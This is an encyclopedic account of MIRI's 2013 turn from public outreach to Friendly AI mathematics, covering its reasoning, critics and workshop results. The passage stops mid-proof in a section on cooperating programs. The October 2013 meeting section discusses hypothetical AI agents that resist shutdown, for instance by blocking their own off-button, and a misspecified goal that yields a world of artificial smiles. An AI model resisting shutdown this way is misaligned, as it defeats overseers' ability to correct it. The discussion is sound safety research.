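# "MIRI's Strategy for 2013" and the institute's shift from public outreach to technical research

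## The institute before 2013 and what the April post changed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, and much of its effort went into a yearly conference and a community website about clear thinking. On 13 April 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published a blog post about its plans for the year. "MIRI's Strategy for 2013" announced that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of "Friendly AI" (MIRI, 2013). This is MIRI's term for an AI that improves itself stably and has humane values. Most researchers now call the underlying problem AI alignment.

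Almost all the evidence about how the institute reached these decisions comes from its own newsletters, fundraising appeals and strategic plan, and from its director's reviews of his own work. There are few outside checks, mainly tax filings and a press release from the conference's buyer.

### From an AI project to a movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, by its chief executive Malo Bourgon, they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then examined that assumption and concluded that it was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

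Muehlhauser described the founding differently in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), writing that the institute began from the premise that creating Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, offers some support for his account. It gives the institute's official purpose from 2000 to 2006 as to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two accounts are probably compatible. The founders seem to have wanted a benevolent AI from the start, but by 2003 Yudkowsky had changed his view of whether benevolence would come by itself.

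The early institute tried to build a programming language, Flare, which it launched in 2001 and cancelled in 2003. That same year, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality. Over the next decade, finding the right people took precedence over the technical work they would eventually do.

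Bourgon dates the community-building years to roughly 2006–2012. The Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI and related technology, was first held at Stanford in May 2006. By 2011 it drew about 1,000 people, with speakers such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Peter Norvig. Yudkowsky started the website Less Wrong in February 2009 with essays he had written for another blog. He finished the series, known as the Sequences, two months later, and by 2011 the site had more than 100,000 visitors a month.

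These were different kinds of outreach. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, written in January 2014, Muehlhauser distinguished direct outreach, which presented the institute's concern about superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which spread ideas, such as applied rationality, that make people readier to hear that concern. Yudkowsky had begun with direct appeals, but according to Muehlhauser they attracted people who liked future technology and did not reason well about it. Yudkowsky wrote the essays to address this problem. When the institute announced a cut to "outreach" in 2013, it mainly meant the Summit.

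### The plan of 2011 and the sale of the Summit

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 named three core strategies: solve open problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, gather people and money, and run the organisation better. The institute wanted to hand rationality training to another organisation so that it could focus on Friendly AI research. But it meant to keep its conference, the Summit, which was beginning to make a profit, and to take it abroad if that would be profitable.

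The institute spun off its rationality training first. It had run a one-week "minicamp" and a longer "boot camp" in the summer of 2011. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the successor organisation existed on paper that July as the Feynman Foundation and became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, left to run it. Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) that CFAR was by then operating entirely on its own funding.

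The institute sold the Summit because Singularity University, which taught leaders and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies, asked for it in late 2011. In mid-2012 the institute entered negotiations and provisionally decided to reduce its outreach if the sale went through. Muehlhauser wrote in the 2014 review that the institute would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through. He called the reduction announced in April 2013 largely a continuation of that earlier decision. In April, then, he was defending a choice the institute had provisionally made most of a year earlier, while it was negotiating the sale.

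The offer also suited what Muehlhauser already wanted. He had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012), a goal-by-goal review from the middle of that year, he wrote that supporters were anxious to see the institute move from movement-building to Friendly AI research, and that he had been fighting for this since he took the job. He also reported that the institute had done little to estimate the level of AI risk, that Yudkowsky's rationality books were on hold, and that overall the institute was "a bit behind" where he had hoped, largely because of the effort spent launching CFAR.

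In the April post, Muehlhauser assessed his own plan and declared the short-term goals of 2011 largely accomplished. The detailed check supports him on CFAR, publications and donor relations, but much less on solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, which he said he had never expected to be doing by the end of 2012.

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org web domain, and that the institute would change its name and stay on as co-producer in some later years. The announcement did not give a price. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* list $332,324 from "sales of assets" in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after nothing in the two years before. The total cannot be taken as the price of the Summit because the summary figures do not identify what the institute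 sold.

The institute's income from its own programmes fell from $295,086 in 2012, nearly a fifth of all revenue, to $1,203 in 2013. Most of the 2012 programme income presumably came from the Summit. Total spending fell by almost half, from $1.31 million to $0.70 million, in 2013, the institute's first year as a research organisation.

### December 2012 to April 2013

Muehlhauser told supporters about the change straight away, writing in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that after 12 years spent largely on movement-building it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute would spend a much larger share of the money it raised on research and put most of the proceeds of the sale into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

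The new name followed on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that the institute had agreed to drop the old one to avoid confusion with Singularity University. Researchers it consulted had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", so it chose a very general one. A month later, *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) already described the move to technical research as recent. The staff also changed. The media director left in January, the Summit's organiser had moved away and did not return after the sale, and in April the institute gave up its full-time executive assistant, citing the shift to technical research.

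The first of the April decisions would therefore have been little news to a regular reader of the newsletter. It was less clear what sort of research the institute would do. Muehlhauser reported "dozens of hours" of strategic planning between January and March 2013, with input from more than 20 outside advisers, whom he did not name. He seems to have changed his own mind in this period. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record published by a grant-making organisation, he dated his move from strategy research to technical research to the beginning of 2013 and said his reasons differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. The direction was not wholly new, since he had said in the December press release that the institute was looking to hire mathematicians, but the planning settled how far mathematics should take priority over everything else.

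### Three kinds of research

To explain the choice, Muehlhauser sorted the institute's past work into three kinds. Expository research organises and explains what specialists already know but have not written up clearly. His examples included much of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book on machine superintelligence.

Strategic research asks how AI is likely to develop and which actions today would improve the outcome. One paper he listed, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them about when it would arrive. They reported that many forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever decade they were writing in. (The institute has since attached a notice to its account of the paper, warning that the findings rest on an error in the dataset.)

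Friendly AI research, the remaining kind, concerns how to build a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser divided it further, and most of the post's argument depends on this division. A Friendly AI philosophy problem is one so confusing that nobody can yet state it precisely. His example was the extrapolation of human values, which roughly means working out what people would want if they had more time to think and to resolve the contradictions in what they want now. It is unclear what would count as a solution.

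A Friendly AI math problem is one that a mathematician can start on without first settling what it means. The example was the "Löbian obstacle" to self-modifying systems. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and is considering replacing itself with an improved successor that also reasons in T. Before approving the replacement, it would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If □P means "T proves P", then T must prove □P → P for every statement P. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. If T proved the guarantee for every P, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent AI of this type cannot prove the general guarantee about an equally strong successor that self-improvement seems to need.

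Muehlhauser hoped that all the philosophy problems would eventually become math problems. As precedents, he cited Claude Shannon's mathematical treatment of information in 1948 and Andrey Kolmogorov's of complexity in 1965. But in 2013 the institute would prioritize problems that were already mathematical, because of the kind of work it could pay for and the kind established researchers would take up.

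Some of the other work continued. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategic research, and Yudkowsky had just spent most of January to March on it. Strategic research would still take only a minority of the research budget, and the institute planned little expository work. It also kept its small part in the Summit, but no Summit took place in 2013, and by January 2014 Singularity University had not scheduled another.

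### Four activities, and a reluctance to hire

The post listed what the institute would do to produce the mathematics:

- It would hold several research workshops. Four people had attended the first, in November 2012, and a second with 12 participants was under way when the post appeared. Later ones would probably have four to eight people and cost about $5,000 each.
- Yudkowsky would write up open problems, starting with the Löbian obstacle, so that mathematicians could see what there was to work on. This was overdue. Muehlhauser had told readers to expect the series from late August 2012, and in December he was still listing it as a plan.
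- The institute would host visiting fellows, since a stay there was often the best way for a researcher to get up to speed on its agenda.
- It might hire new mathematical researchers, "but we might not".

The last item is a retreat from the institute's position four months earlier. In its fundraising appeal, *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the institute had promised to "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent" to launch a Friendly AI team. By April, Muehlhauser said that money for new researchers was somewhat short, but that the more important reason for not yet hiring was what he called Lean Nonprofit principles, which meant testing guesses quickly and cheaply before committing to any of them. Nobody knew how to produce this sort of mathematics efficiently. Small workshops would let the institute vary the format and the people each time, whereas a salaried post would tie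 it to one guess. Hiring would become more likely once the institute had evidence about what worked.

### The change to the bylaws

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also differed on whether the institute should ever build a Friendly AI itself. Yudkowsky usually spoke as though MIRI, or something functionally equivalent, would build it, while Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should try. They reached a compromise when updating the bylaws in early 2013, which Muehlhauser described in a note to his June 2013 post. The revised mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Under it, the institute would do research, raise awareness, advise people around the world, and "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

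Muehlhauser italicised "as necessary" in his note. He hoped it would never be necessary, and he acknowledged that few people gave a nonprofit research organisation much chance of building AI first. But he would not rule it out, because he worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until too little time remained to develop the mathematics. Creating a Friendly AI, the institute's whole stated purpose in 2000, was now the last of four activities, and a conditional one. MIRI has kept the clause ever since, and it is still part of the official mission in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024.

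## The reasons given for the shift, and the objections raised in 2013

In MIRI's April post, Muehlhauser gave two reasons for doing less outreach. He doubted that more of it would add much, and he thought other groups were better placed to do it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had recently increased its own outreach on AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was beginning to. Both had the prestige of an elite university, which MIRI could not match. He pointed to the press coverage of CSER in November 2012.

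The point about prestige is the stronger of the two. He offered no figures for the other, and he acknowledged that outreach had introduced thousands of people to the institute's mission and greatly expanded its networks. The CSER coverage cannot have started the change, because the institute had provisionally decided to cut outreach some months before the coverage appeared.

### Why mathematics

Muehlhauser thought exposition had been very useful. Thousands of people read the institute's short explanations on its website, and staff sent papers to dozens of new contacts every month. But the basics were now in print, and Bostrom's book and a survey article by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy were on the way, so he saw little value in paying for more exposition.

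He rated strategic research higher, provided it was good, and gave three reasons for spending only a minority of the budget on it:

- Good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and analytic ability, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis.
- MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on its technical side, and the institute's workshops made it a hub for such research. (The claim about a hub was thin at a time when MIRI was only on its second workshop.)
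- Mathematics won academic traction more easily. Strategic research crosses disciplines, has to speculate, and rests on assumptions that other researchers may reject, such as the "orthogonality thesis" that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. A mathematician with the right background can understand a precise problem quickly and enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk at all.

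He repeated the first and third reasons to explain why he preferred Friendly AI mathematics to Friendly AI philosophy. All three reasons concern what the institute could buy, what it was good at and who would take notice. None of the three was that the mathematical problems mattered most, and several of the year's objections concerned this omission.

### What the Gowers comment can show

Muehlhauser gave one example as evidence of traction. The institute had posted on its blog a draft about a new way of combining logic with probability. Within hours, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented. Muehlhauser later added that Gowers and the mathematical physicist John Baez had been discussing it on the social network Google+.

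One reader commented on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the Less Wrong post about the draft, that their confidence in MIRI's success was still pretty low but much higher than it had been a few days before.

The response shows that eminent mathematicians could follow the problem and find it worth a remark, with no preparation from the institute. That is evidence of traction, since an obscure nonprofit could easily have got no response. But a comment takes minutes, and the institute needed researchers to take up the work. Baez had posted about the draft himself, so his readership may partly explain the speed of the response. Muehlhauser also did not report how a similar audience responded to a strategy paper, so the two cannot be compared. And interest in the logic need not lead to interest in AI risk.

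Later evidence was modest but supported the same conclusion. MIRI (2013) reported that Paul Christiano, who devised the approach, presented it at Harvard on 15 October as part of a series of logic talks. After the institute's December workshop, Baez expressed thanks for a summary of the results and added links to it in his own article.

### Muehlhauser's other reasons, and Yudkowsky's

Muehlhauser gave a longer list elsewhere, in comments on Less Wrong and in the October conversation on record at Open Philanthropy.

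Muehlhauser thought technical problems attracted the most capable people, some of whom would then turn to strategy, so focusing on technical work might in the long run help strategy more than focusing on strategy itself. His example was Christiano, an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist who had co-written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. A technical puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI first interested Christiano. He then spent more than 200 hours talking to MIRI's Carl Shulman and became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the most useful strategists in the field.

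Muehlhauser also expected that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to build a Friendly AI. These included how much harder it is to build than any other powerful AI, whether developers can add safety to an arbitrary design or must design for it from the start, and how much of the research is safe to publish. He compared the institute to a start-up, which should plan for a while and then learn the rest by making its product.

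Finally, somebody had to make technical progress, and he did not think anyone else would. Other groups now did much of the institute's earlier work, including strategic research. If AI came surprisingly soon, "say in 20 years", MIRI, FHI and their friends might be the only ones prepared. He thought that even if MIRI never built an AI itself, the world would be better off with more safety research available when powerful AI was close.

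Yudkowsky's reason was much simpler. He thought civilisation was not handling the problem and did not expect that to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching an AI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe. The builders would have to care about safety from the start, far more than any existing project did. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do the research, and he did not much expect them to influence anyone else.

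The difference affects what would count as success. A good theorem in a journal has some value on Muehlhauser's account no matter who builds the first powerful AI, but on Yudkowsky's it has value mainly if it reaches a project that is already unusually careful, which might have to be MIRI's own.

### Wei Dai's case for strategy

Wei Dai, a programmer who had independently reached some of Yudkowsky's ideas in decision theory, accepted most of the institute's premises and still thought it had its priorities wrong. He argued the point with Muehlhauser in late summer 2013, in the comments under an earlier post of his own, *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*

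He argued that Friendly AI looked hard to build, and that every sensible precaution multiplied the resources a careful team would need and slowed it further relative to rivals who took none. The mathematics of Friendly AI might also help those rivals, because its problems are closely tied to those of building any general AI. Some of the clever people the workshops attracted might move into making AI more capable. He thought popularising this research would probably do harm, or at best have highly uncertain effects. He saw no such danger in strategic research, where talented people were plainly scarce, and asked why MIRI held no workshops on it.

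Muehlhauser objected to the charge that MIRI made "almost no efforts" on strategy. He pointed out that he interviewed experts about it, that the institute had paid Shulman's salary for years, and that most of its publications were strategic. The year's output supports him. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers aimed at journals, two of them already published, and four chapters in a scholarly book. But Wei Dai's complaint was mostly about drawing other people in, which a list of papers does not address.

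Wei Dai and Muehlhauser's most useful disagreement was about how hard it was to buy strategic research. Wei Dai argued that it could not be so hard, since he found it easy to write strategic posts that readers valued. Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had mostly thought of those ideas already. Wei Dai asked why they had not written them down, and whether it was crazy to go into the most important event in history with two or three people having thought deeply about it. Muehlhauser agreed that it was, and said he had tried many times to get the ideas written down. He said that more pay would not make Yudkowsky or Shulman write faster, and that hiring people to interview them and write up notes had mostly failed.

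Wei Dai used this answer to criticize the April post. He argued that if the insiders were not going to publish, newcomers only had to catch up with what was public, and it was wrong to discourage them by suggesting otherwise. He also pointed out that Muehlhauser had been inconsistent in writing that newcomers could not catch up for lack of clear write-ups, but that more exposition would add little. Muehlhauser explained that he had meant basic introductions, which 20 or more people could write. He edited the post to limit his doubt about further exposition to work "of the kind we can easily purchase".

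Wei Dai had the stronger argument here. Strategic research took so much effort partly because too little exposition existed, and the institute had decided to do little about that. But Muehlhauser did try an easier alternative. He promised to post some quick, unpolished thoughts on one strategic question to see whether a discussion would follow, and later reported that the experiment seemed to have failed, though one post is a very small sample.

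Muehlhauser and Wei Dai also discussed whether the mathematics itself was dangerous. Muehlhauser asked whether Wei Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. Wei Dai was not sure, because an almost Friendly AI might be worse than one indifferent to people. A slightly wrong version of human values could produce vast suffering, while an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Muehlhauser agreed that this deserved more analysis and thought technical work would clarify it more than anything else. His argument that strategic insight comes from building was still a prediction. When asked what strategic information the technical work had produced so far, he answered "very little", because the institute had not been doing it for long.

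Wei Dai raised a different worry with Yudkowsky in the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, another of his posts from that summer. Philosophers have rarely reached final answers, and Wei Dai feared that Yudkowsky would get the philosophy wrong and believe he had it right, not that he would fail and waste donors' money. He pointed out that the inventors of Bayesian decision theory had missed problems that others later found in it. Yudkowsky thought that the hard problems of philosophy had short answers once the confusion was gone, and that philosophers who still disagreed about free will worked so differently from him that their record was little evidence about his chances.

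Christiano disagreed with them both. He saw no strong reason to think that a good outcome required solving such problems first. He would tentatively favour an intervention that sped up serious safety work roughly twice as much as it sped up AI, whereas he understood Wei Dai to think that no ratio would be good enough.

### The meeting of October 2013

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called a meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky on 27 October because he kept having conversations about how bad MIRI's strategy was without really knowing what the institute was doing or why. The people he had been having those conversations with also came. They were Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

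MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript of the meeting and a summary of twelve disagreements. Steinhardt drafted the summary, and Yudkowsky rewrote his own side of it. Yudkowsky was involved in all twelve disagreements and Muehlhauser in none, so the meeting tested Yudkowsky's case much more than the case made in the April post.

Karnofsky wanted to know whether the technical results were likely to help either a future MIRI team or anyone else, and whether the institute was engaging the right people. He thought Friendly AI was so hard that nobody should attempt the deepest parts until better AI tools could help. Even then, he thought it would take a decentralised field of brilliant academics, like string theory, rather than a team Yudkowsky had trained himself.

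Yudkowsky replied that progress might be too fast to leave time for this, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe. He would have liked a large academic field, but he could not picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI and nobody had known five years earlier how to build an unfriendly one.

#### Safety from the ground up

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be part of a design from the beginning. He thought that the more technical safety work researchers do, the later in development they can add its results. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the builders before they begin. That need for outreach conflicts somewhat with the decision to cut it, unless the builders already share the concern, as Yudkowsky assumed they would have to.

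In reply, Yudkowsky accepted that developers could engineer much of an AI loosely. If a system checks its proofs, for instance, it hardly matters what produces them. He wanted rigour where the system modifies itself or directly sets its own policies, because an error there could permanently change its purpose. He thought a team that began with a safe architecture could leave many parts unconstrained, but he was much more pessimistic about a team that built a powerful conglomerate first and then tried to fit a safe architecture on top.

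Yudkowsky thought testing was not enough, because a superintelligence would face choices that no earlier trial had sampled. He did accept statistical guarantees in simpler cases, and would trust the next draw from a well-mixed barrel after 1,000 good ones. But an AI that can make people happy only by making them smile, for example, might pass 10,000 trials and then become powerful enough to cover the world in artificial smiling faces.

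Steinhardt and Amodei found the example implausible because an AI that understood happiness so crudely would have failed long before. Yudkowsky replied that the error would not be in the AI's understanding, since it would know the difference perfectly well, but in its programmers' understanding of its goal. A system can notice when false beliefs lead to failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal.

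Steinhardt agreed that specifying how an AI should acquire its goals was a real problem, but he expected commercial developers to have good reason to solve it. He gave the example of software that infers a driver's preferences by watching them drive. Yudkowsky pointed out that the programmers had already sorted the roads into types for the software, and he doubted that commercial work would get as far as human values before it was too late.

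#### Learned components and transparency

Amodei asked whether learned components would make a Friendly AI unsafe. His example was a visual system that Google might sell in 10 or 20 years, which would be about as good as the human one but would have learned its abilities statistically and have workings that nobody could fully interpret. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include it if its makers understood the learning algorithm and it was used only for perception. He would worry if it steered the AI's own thinking, or if it was a jumble of evolving programs that nobody understood.

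The dispute then turned to transparency. Amodei argued that people could ask an AI to predict what its plans would lead to and shut it down if they disliked the answer. Yudkowsky expected the explanations to be too long and strange to check. He said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier, and Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate.

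Yudkowsky was pessimistic because, in his reading of the field's history, researchers first find an algorithm that works and only then try to interpret it, giving up if that is hard. Steinhardt thought researchers did both at the same time. When Yudkowsky said of neural networks that "they lost, right?", Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. Steinhardt was right, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. But Yudkowsky's claim that developers put performance before understanding has held up fairly well.

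#### Who should do the work

Steinhardt had objected early on to Muehlhauser's talk of attracting the most intelligent people. He said that people have different skills, and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for this. Karnofsky agreed that MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics would pay attention.

Yudkowsky replied by describing what academics in general lacked. In his experience, people who invented schemes for Friendly AI did not then attack them the way a cryptographer would attack a new cipher. Karnofsky thought people behave this way simply because they do not take the subject seriously. In his view, academics lacked a habit of choosing problems by their importance, and once they were working on Friendly AI for whatever reason, the rest would follow. Amodei objected that all the evidence came from Friendly AI,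 the field whose importance was in question, and asked for an example from another field. Yudkowsky did not give one. He said he had observed that others made very little progress but had no good theory of why.

The participants disagreed less than they seemed to. Late in the discussion, Muehlhauser said the dispute confused him because he saw engaging academics as a large part of his job, and Yudkowsky added that he had just lectured at MIT. They still disagreed about which academics to approach and how. Amodei thought a clear description of a problem in English, with an argument for caring about it, would be enough for others to take it on. Yudkowsky believed he had to solve 50 to 80 per cent of the problem first.

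In a follow-up conversation in January 2014, summarised by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt suggested that MIRI's culture and way of communicating put researchers off more than the length of its arguments did. He would start from badly engineered systems and the spread of autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted a piece along those lines, but said that some people were not excited by the framing.

#### The choice of problems

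Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI worked on the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of proving that an equally strong successor is trustworthy, because any solution would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said that he met this misunderstanding constantly, and that the final theory might avoid the obstacle altogether. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for others to work on and offered a way into the larger question of how a system can reason about itself. This applies the April post's argument from traction to a single problem. It is a reasonable way to begin, but it leaves open whether the work would matter if it succeeded.

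Towards the end, Karnofsky noted that they had not discussed whether MIRI's research agenda was good. They spent most of the remaining time on two candidate problems. Yudkowsky proposed one about a self-modifying agent that keeps its own shutdown button. Steinhardt was much more excited by the other, which asked how an AI, even with unlimited computing power, could learn a goal it does not yet know.

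Steinhardt first offered a program that regularly reads an input and halts if it is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine, not of the agent running on it, and that the agent could build itself a new machine without the shutdown button. An agent trying to stack red blocks as high as possible will stack fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that pursues its goal subject to a fixed rule that it must halt on the signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that the agent could obey the rule and still put its hand in front of the button, and Steinhardt agreed.

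Steinhardt concluded that the hard version depended on several other unsolved problems, including how to describe an agent that is part of its own environment, and that it was not the right problem to work on yet. He would start with one of those other problems that had few prerequisites. Yudkowsky replied that he had got from "build a Friendly AI" to the shutdown button in exactly this way.

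## The research workshops and what they produced

The workshops began with a week-long trial in Berkeley in November 2012, where Yudkowsky, Christiano and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, worked on the Löbian obstacle. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the group spent the week proving that successive versions of an idea Christiano had brought either could not work or would not yield a self-modifying AI. They found a version that looked like it might work a day after the workshop was scheduled to end.

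Muehlhauser wrote in his review of MIRI's 2013 research that this success had suggested holding more workshops. One good week is thin evidence for a strategy, but repeating it took few resources. The institute held five workshops in 2013. The descriptions below are based on Muehlhauser's review and the list of participants in MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

| Workshop | Length | People | Topic | Main result |
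|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | 1 week | 4 | Löbian obstacle | "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" |
| April 2013, Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12 | Many open problems at once | "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" |
| July 2013, Berkeley | 1 week | 8 | Löbian obstacle, probabilities for mathematical statements | A proof that one way of learning mathematics by induction can fail |
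| September 2013, Berkeley | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | Extensions of the April work, new toy problems |
| November 2013, Oxford | 1 week | 11 | Self-reflective agents, probabilistic logic | Partial results that fed into December |
| December 2013, Berkeley | 1 week | 13 | Same as November | Seven short reports |

In April, the institute expected its later workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each, but only the July workshop was that small. Muehlhauser wrote that the April workshop had encouraged the institute to hold more workshops on a smaller scale, but December's was larger than April's. His review does not include the workshops' actual costs.

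The institute held the April workshop partly to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute later. It had planned for all twelve people to attend the first nine days and only the original four to stay after that, but five stayed throughout (MIRI, 2013).

The July workshop made less progress per day, by Muehlhauser's estimate, and its main result was negative. Some mathematical statements say that every whole number has a property that a computer can check one number at a time. Someone who learned mathematics the way scientists learn about nature would become more confident in such a statement with each number that passed the check. The participants proved that a system of probabilities that becomes certain of all the true statements of this kind can also give zero probability to true statements of a more complex kind. These say that for every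 number there is another that stands in some relation to it.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up this result that month, but MIRI didn't release their report until December 2014. Such delays were common, and the institute tried to avoid them at the December workshop. As Benja Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, participants wrote up their results "in quick and somewhat dirty form" during the week and in the days after it.

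### Truth and probability

The logician Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that a formal language expressive enough to describe its own sentences cannot define which of them are true. If it could, it would contain a sentence G that amounts to "G is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false. Logicians usually respond by defining truth for one language inside a richer one, or by leaving sentences such as G undefined. According to the paper extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the second approach leaves far too much undefined. An AI reasoning about itself would constantly run into this problem.

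Christiano proposed giving the language a symbol for probability instead of one for truth. P(φ) is the probability that a system gives to a sentence φ. The system should be able to make statements about P, and those statements should be accurate.

The paradox returns if the system knows its own probabilities exactly. Let G now be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 30 per cent". The system cannot consistently give G any probability. If it gives G a probability below 30 per cent, it knows that G is true and should be certain of it. If it gives G 30 per cent or more, it knows that G is false and should give it zero.

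The reflection principle in the paper asks for slightly less. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The quotation marks show that the system is referring to the sentence φ. The system is certain that its probability for φ lies within any range that contains it, however narrow, but it need not know the exact value. It can now consistently assign G a probability of exactly 30 per cent. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, and it assigns a 30 per cent probability to the figure being slightly below 30 per cent, which is what G asserts. The group used a fixed-point theorem to show that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every sentence at once.

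Yudkowsky announced this as a possible "fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem. He acknowledged that the proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but not how to compute one, and that the group had not worked out whether the result would help an AI approve its successor.

Readers found further problems within days. One noticed that a missing mark made the main theorem trivial as printed, and the authors restored the mark. Another described an agent choosing between a guaranteed payoff of 5 and a gamble that it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of paying 10. The agent can satisfy the paper's conditions and still take the 5. Because it is certain that it will not gamble, the conditions do little to constrain what it believes would happen if it did. A useful agent would therefore need more than accurate beliefs about its own probabilities.

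### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem still allows an AI to trust an equally strong successor on some statements. The AI's formal system can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ" for any φ that it already proves. But this is little help, because the purpose of building a more capable successor is to have it prove things the AI has not thought of.

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. An AI could therefore approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, and that successor could approve one that reasons in a still weaker system. Each generation would trust less mathematics than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should do. Researchers call an agent "tiling" if it builds similar or better versions of itself that each do the same.

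Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in a June 2013 paper on tiling agents. Yudkowsky had brought a draft to the April workshop and rewrote much of it because of the progress made there. The most promising approach to the obstacle in April was Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism". None of the workshops removed the obstacle. One of Fallenstein's December reports, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), is about the loss of mathematical strength in one version of parametric polymorphism.

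Nik Weaver, a mathematician from outside the institute, replied to the paper with one of his own and gave a tutorial on it on the first day of the December workshop. This is better evidence of academic interest than the Gowers comment because Weaver worked on the problem himself.

The most important later development suggests that the obstacle depends on treating an AI as a theorem prover. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong, who attended two of the 2013 workshops, with noticing that year that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not go on to show that such agents can trust their successors, but the 2025 paper sketches basic results of that kind. Yudkowsky had allowed in October 2013 that the final theory might avoid the obstacle altogether, which makes this less embarrassing for him. But it means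 much of the year's effort went into a difficulty specific to one simplified model.

### Two programs that prove they will cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to standard game theory, both should defect if they play only once and cannot inspect each other's reasoning.

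The situation is different if the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Researchers had known since the 1980s that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But such programs are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

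*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that respond to what their opponent does rather than how its code is written. The simplest example, FairBot, searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

The outcome when two FairBots meet is not obvious, because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Let A be the statement "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B the statement "program 2 cooperates with program 1". As before, □ means "there is a proof that".

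1. Program 1 cooperates if there is a proof that program 2 does, so □B → A. Likewise □A → B. Both facts follow from the source code, so arithmetic can prove them.
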